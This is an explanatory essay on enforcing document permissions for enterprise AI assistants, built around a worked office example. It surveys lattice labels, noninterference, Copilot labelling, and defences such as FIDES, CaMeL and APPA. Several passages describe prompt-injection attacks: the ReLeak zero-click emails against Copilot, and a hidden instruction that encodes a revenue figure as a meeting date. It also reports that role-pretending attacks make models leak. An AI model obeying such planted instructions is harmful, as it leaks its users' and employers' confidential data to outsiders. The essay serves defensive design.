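Repair would have kept the board paper from Dana, and it needs no new software because every product already checks access lists. But it only corrects mistakes. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect documents that assistants search, points out that preventing all unauthorised retrieval does not address what happens when the user is authorised. Dana is allowed to open all four records that point to a merger, and whoever set each access list had a good reason to include her.

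A right for machine processing would let an owner decide that Dana may read an item but her assistant may not. Microsoft's DLP rule already works much like this. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018), a web standard for writing licences, specifies a finer version, with separate actions for reading, indexing, translating, converting text to speech and deriving new works. An owner could use these actions to allow a screen reader but forbid summaries.

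A right to process data cannot allow harmless answers while blocking harmful ones, because the same processing produces both. An assistant with the right to process room bookings can tell Dana which room is free on Tuesday, but it can also use the bookings to work out the merger. Without the right, it can do neither. The right also doesn't limit who sees the answer, so an assistant that may process a file for Dana could still post the answer where Eli will read it.

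Rules about what people may learn come closest to what the employer wants, which is to keep Dana from finding out about the merger, whichever file reveals it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) partly does this by basing each decision on the user's permissions and the knowledge that the query implies. But an answer can reveal much more than the query implies, as when someone asks why the meeting rooms are always full. Software also can't observe what a person has learned. If a colleague has told Dana about the lawyers, an answer that means nothing to Eli may confirm the merger for her. And an assistant can't protect the merger unless it has been told about it, so the company needs a list of protected facts, which becomes its most sensitive file.

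Repair takes the least effort of these, so it is the right place to start. A machine right suits the second supplier's price list, because the employer promised that no AI would process it. Rules about learning are worth the effort for the few secrets that have a named owner. Most other files need a permission that is more specific than "read".

### Splitting "read" into operations

A rule is useful only if someone can tell when it has been broken. The table splits "read" into seven operations and adds two conditions, purpose and audience, that can apply to any of them.

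| Part of the permission | What counts as a violation | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A search result or answer reveals that the item exists to someone without this right | Yes, for titles and links; hints are harder |
| Read | The system displays the item's own text to someone without this right | Yes |
| Quote | New text repeats eight or more words in a row from the item | Yes, by comparing the texts |
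| Summarise | An answer restates something in the item for someone without this right | Partly; it can log that the model received the item, but not what the model took from it |
| Combine | The assistant uses the item in one answer with another item that the rule excludes | Yes, if it treats every item the model received as used |
| Infer | An answer states a protected fact that no source states | No |
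| Pass on | Someone gives the item, or text derived from it, to a person outside its audience | Only in systems the organisation controls |
| Purpose | Someone uses the item for a task the rule does not cover | No |
| Audience | A person who can open the answer is not among its permitted readers | Yes, if the access lists are complete |

The limit of eight words is arbitrary. A lower limit would catch more copying, but it would also flag stock phrases such as "within thirty days of the invoice date".

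"Infer" is the hardest part to enforce. Someone must list the protected facts in advance, and then a person or a model must judge whether an answer reveals one. Even then, the rule can apply only to what the assistant writes, because no permission can stop Dana from reading four records and drawing her own conclusion.

The W3C standard has counterparts for most of this list, including actions called "extract", "aggregate" and "distribute". It treats purpose and recipient as constraints on a rule, and an owner can require someone to fulfil a duty, such as obtaining consent, before a permission takes effect. The standard has no action for inferring, probably because licences govern what people do with a work, not what they conclude from it.

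Most of the nine fields need defaults, because filling them all in for Dana's 40,000 documents would take 360,000 decisions. "Summarise" could follow "read" unless the owner says otherwise, and "quote" could follow the existing EXTRACT right. Software can work out the audience automatically, using a fifty-year-old rule.

### Denning's lattice rule

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every item a security class and wrote A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. Text made from an item in class A and an item in class B belongs to their join, written A ⊕ B. The join is the least restrictive class that satisfies the first of these conditions, and the second follows from it:

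- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

The condition that both sources may flow into the join stops people from getting around a restriction by combining restricted data with something empty. Denning noted that if a program could release a + b but not a, someone could run it with b set to zero to obtain a. Without this condition, Dana could get around the restriction on a confidential file by asking the assistant to combine it with a blank page. The other condition lets anyone who may receive both sources also receive what the assistant makes from them, so the rule is no stricter than necessary.

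When the classes form a single ranking, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, the join is simply the higher of the two. When each class is a list of permitted readers, the join is the overlap between the lists. *APPA* (2026), a recent design for controlling AI agents, uses labels of this kind. If R(x) is the set of people who may read item x, an answer made from n items has the readers:

R(answer) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

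Suppose Dana asks whether to switch suppliers. The assistant uses a cost sheet open to Dana, Eli and Fay, and a legal memo open to Dana, Fay and Gus:

{Dana, Eli, Fay} ∩ {Dana, Fay, Gus} = {Dana, Fay}

Eli isn't allowed to see the memo and Gus isn't allowed to see the cost sheet, so neither is allowed to see the answer. If Dana asked in a channel that all four can read, the assistant would have to reply to her privately.

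The rule applies regardless of what the assistant does with its sources. If Dana asks only for a yes or no, that one word has the same two permitted readers as a full copy of both documents. This seems excessive, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem, so for now a system has to assume that the output carries the labels of everything the model received. The paper suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones that estimate how much an output reveals about each source.

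Denning's model also separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. Lampson's table covers only the right to access. Under the lattice rule, Dana's assistant would have to check whether Gus may see the cost sheet before giving him its figures.

### How Copilot's version differs

Copilot's label inheritance resembles the lattice rule. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal that draws on a "Highly Confidential" analysis and a "Confidential" brief becomes "Highly Confidential". But Copilot compares labels by a priority number that administrators set, and Microsoft says only that a higher number "usually" means more sensitive content. So all labels form one ranking, even when they give different people access.

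Suppose the cost sheet has a "Purchasing" label that encrypts it for Dana, Eli and Fay, and the memo has a "Legal" label that encrypts it for Dana, Fay and Gus. "Legal" has the higher number, so if Dana has Copilot write a document from both, the document gets the "Legal" label. Gus can then open it and read figures from the cost sheet, which he is not allowed to see. The employer could add a label for Dana and Fay, who have access to both files, but ten labels can combine in up to 1,013 ways, which is too many for an administrator to maintain.

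When inheritance fails, the result depends on whether Copilot has recognised the source's label. If Copilot recognises the label but can't apply it to the new document, it leaves the text out. This can happen when the document is read-only or the organisation has not made the label available to the user. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that since July, Copilot has also told users when it can't label a file it has generated.

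If Copilot does not recognise a source's label, the text it produces from that source can end up without one. Microsoft says Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels on data from outside sources such as Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool. Dana could ask for a summary of a protected meeting chat and paste it into an ordinary document, which would not inherit the chat's label. Microsoft also lists label inheritance only for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.

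### Too weak for the merger

Even a perfect version of the lattice rule would let Dana learn about the merger. All 5,000 employees may read each of the four records, so the overlap is all 5,000 employees, and the assistant may tell any of them what can be inferred from the records together.

This follows from the definition of the join. If every source may flow to Dana, so may anything made from them. Denning gives the example of a database with names in one class and salaries in another, and says that a system can control names, salaries and pairs of the two separately. The system can keep the pairs from a clerk who may see only the names. But a compilation rule would have to keep them from a clerk who may see both lists, and the system can't do that.

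A person can add what the calculation leaves out by assigning any text about the merger to a stricter class, whatever its sources. Such a rule restricts what people learn, so applying it involves the same difficulties as recognising an inference. NIST has not settled the matter either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether users are authorised to see the aggregated response. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's proposed project would leave out systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, although those can reveal a merger too.

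### Too strict for ordinary answers

The lattice rule also restricts too much. Adding a source can shrink an answer's audience but never enlarge it. Suppose 5% of the documents Dana may open are restricted to her team, and the assistant draws on ten unrelated documents for each answer. The chance that at least one is restricted is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the assistant keeps everything it has read during a conversation, the chance after fifty documents is about 92%. By then, Dana may be unable to share the assistant's answer to a question about the canteen's opening hours.

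Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of AI agents whose labels could only rise. They measured the share of the agents' actions that introduced sensitive information or happened after it arrived. In tasks with 20 actions, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points compared with the best possible layout. Giving all the sensitive work to a few agents reduced the spread. So did using more agents with direct links between them, but someone has to monitor those links. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

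No layout stopped label creep entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels. Their simulation did not run a language model and assumed that agents never forget, so the size of the effect may differ in a real office, but its direction would be the same wherever labels can only rise.

Label creep already affects products. Microsoft says that an agent built with Copilot Studio's agent builder takes the highest label of any source its maker gives it. If the personnel office builds an agent from 200 public policies and one confidential memo, the agent counts as confidential even when someone asks about a public policy, such as parental leave.

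Training a model on company documents raises the same problem. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* argues that only people who may read every training document should be able to use the resulting model. Under that rule, there might be nobody who could use a model trained on all of a company's private files. The researchers instead look for a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Microsoft sells a version of this as Copilot Tuning.

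Raising a file's label can even leak information. Denning observed that people without the new clearance can no longer see the file, and its disappearance can serve as a signal. If Eli could read a draft about suppliers this morning and can't this afternoon, Eli learns that something sensitive has been added to it.

### Noninterference

To lower a label safely, an organisation needs to know what protection it is giving up. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined the strictest standard, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

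Let w be a record of every command that everyone has given, and let w₋G be the same record with the commands of group G deleted. Write see(u, w) for what user u sees after the commands in w. Group G does not interfere with u if, for every possible w:

see(u, w) = see(u, w₋G)

The salary page, the redacted report and the advice about six months' packaging all fail this test. If a payroll clerk had raised Martin's salary from 70,000 to 80,000 in March, the average for the ten packaging designers would have risen from 61,000 to 62,000, and Dana would have seen the change. A different complaint would have left different dates and duties around the black bars in the report. The report would pass only if it stayed the same whatever the investigator wrote, which would make it useless.

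Redaction and summaries exist to let some information through, so they need an exception to noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer provide for one by letting a policy state that one group does not interfere with another except through a particular set of commands. At Dana's company, a policy could let the payroll clerks affect what she sees only through a command called "publish", and reserve that command for one person. This would control who can release information, but not what information they release. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

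The exception also departs from Denning's model, in which permitted flows chain together. In that model, if information may flow from the payroll file to the payroll office, and from the office to Dana's page, it may also flow directly from the file to the page. The company wants to allow both steps but forbid the direct flow. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, describes a 1992 report from the research institute SRI as the accepted extension of noninterference to policies of this kind.

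### Approved release

An approved release is a decision by the person responsible for a source to share a specific piece of derived text with people whom the source's access rule excludes. The record of the release should include the approver, the exact text, the audience, the purpose and any expiry date. The approval does not cover answers to follow-up questions about the text.

When the same question comes up often, the owner could approve a fixed set of answers in advance. For example, the head of logistics could let the assistant tell purchasing staff only to order for three, six or twelve months. A choice among three answers reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but revealing whether Leeds will close takes no more than one bit. If staff normally hear "twelve", the answer "six" may be enough to make Dana suspicious. The owner still has to judge whether the order is worth that risk,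 since limiting the number of bits doesn't rule it out.

Approvers can also miss confidential information in a text. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* describes an outsider, Bob, who emails Alice to suggest a meeting. His email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice's assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a friendly reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

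The approver should therefore see which sources the assistant used as well as the text of the draft. Alice might then have wondered why a reply about a meeting needed the revenue figures. Excluding sources that the recipient isn't allowed to see is safer still, and is the paper's default for assistants that send mail without review. When a person reviews the draft, Alice could consent to using those sources under the paper's proposal. For company secrets such as the revenue figures, the consent should come from their owner, who may not be Alice.

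### Dana's five cases

The rewritten permissions below are for a contract owner who wants to prevent exact copies and further sharing but does not mind if an assistant helps Dana read the contract.

| Item | Old permission | Rewritten permission | What software still cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper | All staff may read it, by mistake | Only board members may find, read or summarise it; the head of logistics may see it and approve advice on orders | Whether Dana guesses the reason for the advice |
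| Supplier contract | Dana may view it but not copy it | Dana may find and read it, and the assistant may summarise it for her alone; no quoting or passing on | Whether she retypes it or tells someone the terms |
| Investigation report | Dana may read the redacted version | The investigator approves the redacted text for named readers; the assistant may not combine it with calendars or staff lists | Whether a reader recognises the complainant |
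| Average salaries | Dana may read the page but not the payroll file | The payroll office approves each page after comparing it with earlier ones; the assistant cannot use the payroll file | Whether colleagues combine the page with what they know about each other's pay |
| Merger records | All staff may read each record | Only staff who handle the invoice and the IT request may read them; the merger team decides who may receive any text about the merger | Whether the remaining records reveal the merger in a way nobody foresaw |

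## Where the rules can be enforced

Dana's rewritten permissions have no effect until software applies them. Her employer could apply them when the assistant looks for sources, when it is about to act, inside the model as it writes, or after it has finished an answer. The choice matters because a check can examine only what exists when it runs. For example, a check at the search step can withhold the board paper, but it can't examine what the assistant later writes about the merger.

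### Filtering the sources

Copilot already filters what it finds by the user's permissions. If the board paper's access list excludes Dana, the model never receives the paper when answering her, so neither her questions nor a mistake by the model can reveal the text. None of the other methods offers a guarantee this simple, but it holds only if the access list is correct, nobody has saved a copy elsewhere, and the company did not train the model on the paper.

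The filter should run before the search ranks its results. Suppose an assistant picks the 20 best passages in the whole company and then removes those Dana isn't allowed to read. If 18 come from board papers that are closed to her, she gets an answer based on two passages, even though hundreds of others she is allowed to read could have helped.

The access list must also be current. Some outside assistants copy a company's files and access lists into their own index. Suppose the index updates every midnight, and the employer removes Eli from the legal team at nine in the morning. For the next 15 hours, the assistant will still answer Eli's questions from the legal memo. The index should process removals before additions, because leaking a file is worse than making someone wait for access.

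An assistant can avoid the delay by fetching files only when someone asks a question, as Anthropic says its SharePoint connector does, but it then depends on SharePoint's own search. It can also search the outside index and check each passage with the original system before the model receives it, which adds a lookup each time. Neither method removes the memo from a conversation where the assistant has already read it. Eli would have to start a new conversation, or the software would have to check the old sources again before each reply.

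Even a perfect filter lets through the four merger records. It also lets through every email in Dana's inbox, including those from strangers.

### A stranger's email

An access list records who may read an item, but not who wrote it or whether an assistant should follow instructions in it. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

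In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) described three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that he and his colleagues at the security company Cato Networks had found. An attacker only had to send an email, which the recipient did not need to open, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a press report. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material, follow the instructions hidden in it and leak private work data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

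In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company Aim Security had found an earlier flaw in Copilot that allowed the first known attack on an AI agent that required no click from the victim. Researchers were still finding similar flaws eighteen months later.

In an attack like this, the access checks can all give the right result. The recipient is allowed to read both their own inbox and the files that leak. The stranger has no permissions but gets to use the recipient's.

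This is a serious weakness in any rule that the model merely follows. An employer might instruct the assistant never to reveal salaries outside the company, but the model receives both that instruction and the stranger's email as text. It will usually obey the right one, but an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. A check outside the model doesn't take the email as input, so the email's wording can't change the result. Such checks can still have faults. In the ReLeak case, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. But once engineers find a fault like that, they can correct the code and test the fix, which is much harder to do with a model's tendency to follow instructions.

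### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) puts the checks in ordinary software around the model. Its system, FIDES, gives each piece of data a list of permitted readers and combines the lists by the lattice rule. It also marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Omar:

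1. The model sees Dana's request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the emails.
2. The software fetches them and marks them as untrusted, since anyone could have written them. If it added them to the conversation, everything the model did afterwards would be untrusted too. It therefore stores them and gives the model only a name for each one, such as "email 1".
3. The model asks a second model to summarise the stored emails. The second model has no tools, so a hidden instruction can spoil the summary but can't make it send anything.
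4. The software stores the summary under another name, with labels based on the emails.
5. The model asks to send the stored summary to Omar. The software first checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient, and that Omar may read the summary.

Some tasks depend on what the emails say. If Dana wants the assistant to book a meeting whenever someone asks for one, the first model has to check whether anyone has. FIDES can restrict the second model's output to "yes" or "no". A stranger might still trigger a false "yes", but can't use that output to pass a paragraph of instructions to the first model.

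Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. A basic assistant running on GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. With the checks switched on, neither it nor FIDES carried out any. FIDES without the checks still carried out 21, so hiding the emails is not what provides the guarantee. The hiding helps the assistant to go on working once the checks are in force, as the share of ordinary tasks completed shows:

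| Setting | Basic assistant, no checks | Basic assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o often confusing the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent.

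The labels in this test were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An employer labeling its own data doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from.

### What FIDES leaves open

FIDES treats Dana's own messages as trusted, so it protects her from strangers but does not protect her employer from her. By default, it checks the assistant's actions but not its replies to the user. That is reasonable if only Dana reads the reply and the source filter has worked correctly. In a Teams channel, the reply also reaches other people, so the software would have to treat it like an email to all of them.

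The readers' rule would stop Bob from getting a revenue figure out of Alice's assistant as a meeting date, because the date would carry the same label as the figure, which Bob isn't allowed to see. But Costa and colleagues note that someone who can observe which actions an assistant takes may still infer something from them. If Bob usually gets a reply within a minute and this time gets none, he may guess that his question involved confidential information. Preventing this would require noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive to be practical.

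The checks also don't ensure that the text is accurate. A hidden instruction could make the second model leave an important email out of the summary, and Omar would receive that summary from Dana with no sign that anything was missing.

### CaMeL and later systems

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two kinds of work more strictly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as isolating control flow (which steps happen) from data flow (what passes between them). One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. Another reads the emails and files but can't use tools. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies the security rules before each action.

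The main difference is that FIDES chooses its next step after each result, while CaMeL fixes the plan before either model reads an email. With CaMeL, a stranger's email can change Dana's summary, but it can't add a step that forwards her files. But CaMeL is a poor fit for open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever the supplier wants", because the plan depends on an email that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

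*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares several rules on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks with FIDES's rules and 62.5% with a rule based on where each value came from. It completed the most, 83.7%, with AgentDojo's own defence, in which a model reads the request and picks the tools that the agent may use. However, that defence does not offer the guarantee that the other rules do, and 20 attacks got past a defence of the same type in tests by Costa and colleagues.

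Newer systems try to reduce the loss by offering a way to continue after a block. Once a conversation contains something the recipient may not see, reading more documents can't remove the restriction. *APPA* therefore lets someone with the authority approve the exact message, or lets an approved program strip out the restricted details. The approval covers only that message and doesn't change the labels, much like the release that the head of logistics might approve.

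The assistant can also avoid the block by reading a risky document in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch returns only a value from a fixed list, and the main conversation keeps its old label. A malicious document can still make the branch return a wrong value.

APPA checks each step twice because tools can combine reading and sending. If a tool opens a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, a check that looks only at the conversation beforehand will find nothing wrong. APPA works out in advance what label the result should have, then checks the actual result before the model sees it. In tests, it completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Even if those runs were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2%, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

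### Rules that the model has to follow

All these systems need labels and extra software. Telling the model who is asking and what that person is allowed to know is far simpler, and researchers have measured how well it works.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that require a database search. Each database had four roles. One could see everything, one only some tables, one only some columns, and one very little. With each question, the model received one role's permissions and had to either write the search or refuse.

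GPT-4o-mini let through 29% of the forbidden questions on one set of databases and 24% on another. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, let through 44% and 39%. When a second model checked each search against the permissions, the four models tested let through 12–16% on the first set and 5–13% on the second, but about 23% of the refusals on the second set were mistakes because the role had permission. Longer and more complicated rules made every approach less reliable. Klisura and colleagues also cite OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented company hierarchies, on which even GPT-4.1 did poorly when several rules applied at once.

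A conventional program produced the correct answers in this experiment by comparing each search with the tables and columns the role was allowed to access. An employer could run such a program instead of the second model. A model is worth using for this only when such a program can't decide, for example when one paragraph of a medical record contains both a patient's address and a diagnosis, and the reader is allowed to see only the address.

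### Permissions inside the model

Another approach is to change how the model works internally. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces recognisably different activations depending on which department the model is told it is answering.

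One method averages the model's activations for each department over a sample of questions. When someone asks a new question, the software measures how far the new activations are from the average for that person's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, it refuses. In between, the software shifts the activations towards the average for the person's department and away from the others, which changes what the model writes.

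*Permit* also adjusts activations, but learns the adjustment for each level of permission from examples. Its test used medical-system documents, with four roles and four levels of access for each. The percentages below are leaks in ordinary questions for *Permit*, and successful attacks for Zhang and colleagues, whose attackers pretended to have a different role:

| Test | No access rules | Rules in the prompt | Adjusted activations |
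|---|---|---|---|
| *Permit*, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| *Permit*, Qwen2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 89–92% | 28–31% | 8–10% |

These are large improvements over rules in the prompt. When users told the model to pretend that they were administrators, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with *Permit*, compared with 14.0% when it had only written rules to follow. All the models are small and fairly old, so a current assistant might follow written rules much better.

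The remaining leaks still add up. People at Dana's company ask the assistant 25,000 questions a day. If one in a hundred of those questions is about something the user isn't allowed to know, a 2.5% leak rate means about six leaks a day. For ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues report violations of only 0.5–0.9%, but their measure counts restricted terms in the answer, so it could miss a secret the model paraphrases.

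Both methods also assume that permissions come in a few classes, such as five departments or four levels. At Dana's company, each file can have its own access list, so two people on the same team may have access to different contracts. Nobody could prepare an adjustment for every combination. *Permit* does not claim a formal guarantee and presents its method as an addition to existing access control. Chain-of-Authorization makes the permission decision part of the model's own reasoning, so it also depends on the model getting that reasoning right.

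### Checking the finished answer

Only a check on the answer can examine the sentence about the merger. It could compare the text with the merger team's list of protected facts, look for long quotations, and confirm that everyone who can open the answer is allowed to read it.

Recognising a protected fact is the hard part. *APPA* warns that content filters can miss a paraphrase and can't replace rules about where information may go. "The finance team is getting to know its Dutch counterparts" might reveal the merger without using any word on the list. A model would catch more paraphrases than a word list, but it would also stop some harmless answers. The software also has to hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, whereas most assistants display text as they write it.

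Limits on repeated questions are useful mainly against bulk copying. If each answer draws on ten documents and the employer allows 100 questions a day, someone would need at least 40 days to go through Dana's 40,000 documents. An employee who asks five questions a day would never notice the limit. The limit would not have protected the board paper, which one question was enough to reveal. Protecting salary statistics requires a privacy budget that all users share.

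### What the log records

Logs help an employer find out what happened, but they don't prevent it. Microsoft's audit record of a Copilot exchange includes the user, the time, the application, and references to the files and other items that Copilot used, with their sensitivity labels. It can also indicate a suspected prompt injection. The record omits the text of the question and answer, which Copilot stores in the user's mailbox. Authorised investigators can search for it there unless a retention policy has deleted it.

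Once the secretary's mistake with the board paper came to light, an investigator could use this record to list everyone whose answers had drawn on the file. For the merger, the record would show four ordinary items with no restrictions, so the investigator would have to read the answer itself to notice a problem. Neither record includes Dana's reason for asking or who read her answer after she copied it into an email.

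A log can also be incomplete. In 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file but not link to it, the audit log could omit the file. Microsoft fixed this that August. Employers should test the log as well as the access rules, by asking the assistant about a known file and checking that the log records it.

Software can also search the logs for leaks that nobody has reported. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tool that looks for the influence of a source even when an agent has paraphrased it, used it to make a decision or remembered it from an earlier session. In 400 test scenarios, the tool was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when information from a source had reached an output. Because it runs after the event, Dana's employer can use it to find out that the revenue figure probably reached Bob, but not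 to stop the email.

### What the checks cost

Refusals and delays affect everyone who uses the assistant, while labelling is mostly work for administrators and file owners.

| Place | Refused work | Labelling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Only what the access list forbids | Accurate access lists, which the company needs anyway | A permission lookup, possibly for each passage |
| Around the model | 16–46 percentage points fewer tasks completed under FIDES with GPT-4o | Readers and trust for all data, and rules for every tool | Extra calls to models and checks before each action |
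| Inside the model | Little loss of permitted information in *Permit*'s tests | Example questions for each class of permission | 10–25% longer for Zhang and colleagues |
| Finished answers | Depends on how many harmless answers the check stops | A list of protected facts | The user waits for the complete answer |

According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), existing flow-control methods add enough delay to limit their use where people need quick answers. Refusals also become more common as tasks get longer. Gregory and colleagues found that agents' labels spread further in simulated tasks with more steps, so a method that works well for single questions may frustrate people who give an assistant long tasks.

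Labelling is probably the greatest obstacle, since few companies have labelled even their confidential files. *APPA* lets companies add labels gradually. An assistant can use data from an unlabelled tool until a check needs the label. An approved program must then supply one, and if it can't, the software blocks the action. The employer could therefore label the tools that send information out first, and label the rest as blocked actions show which labels are missing.

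It could also reserve the most demanding checks for the riskiest cases, when an assistant has read something an outsider wrote and is about to take an action that could carry data out of the company. ReLeak suggests defining such actions broadly, since the victims had asked only ordinary questions. Most of Dana's work would never meet both conditions. A question about parental leave would need only the source filter, while a reply to Bob that used the revenue figure would have to wait for the figure's owner to approve it.
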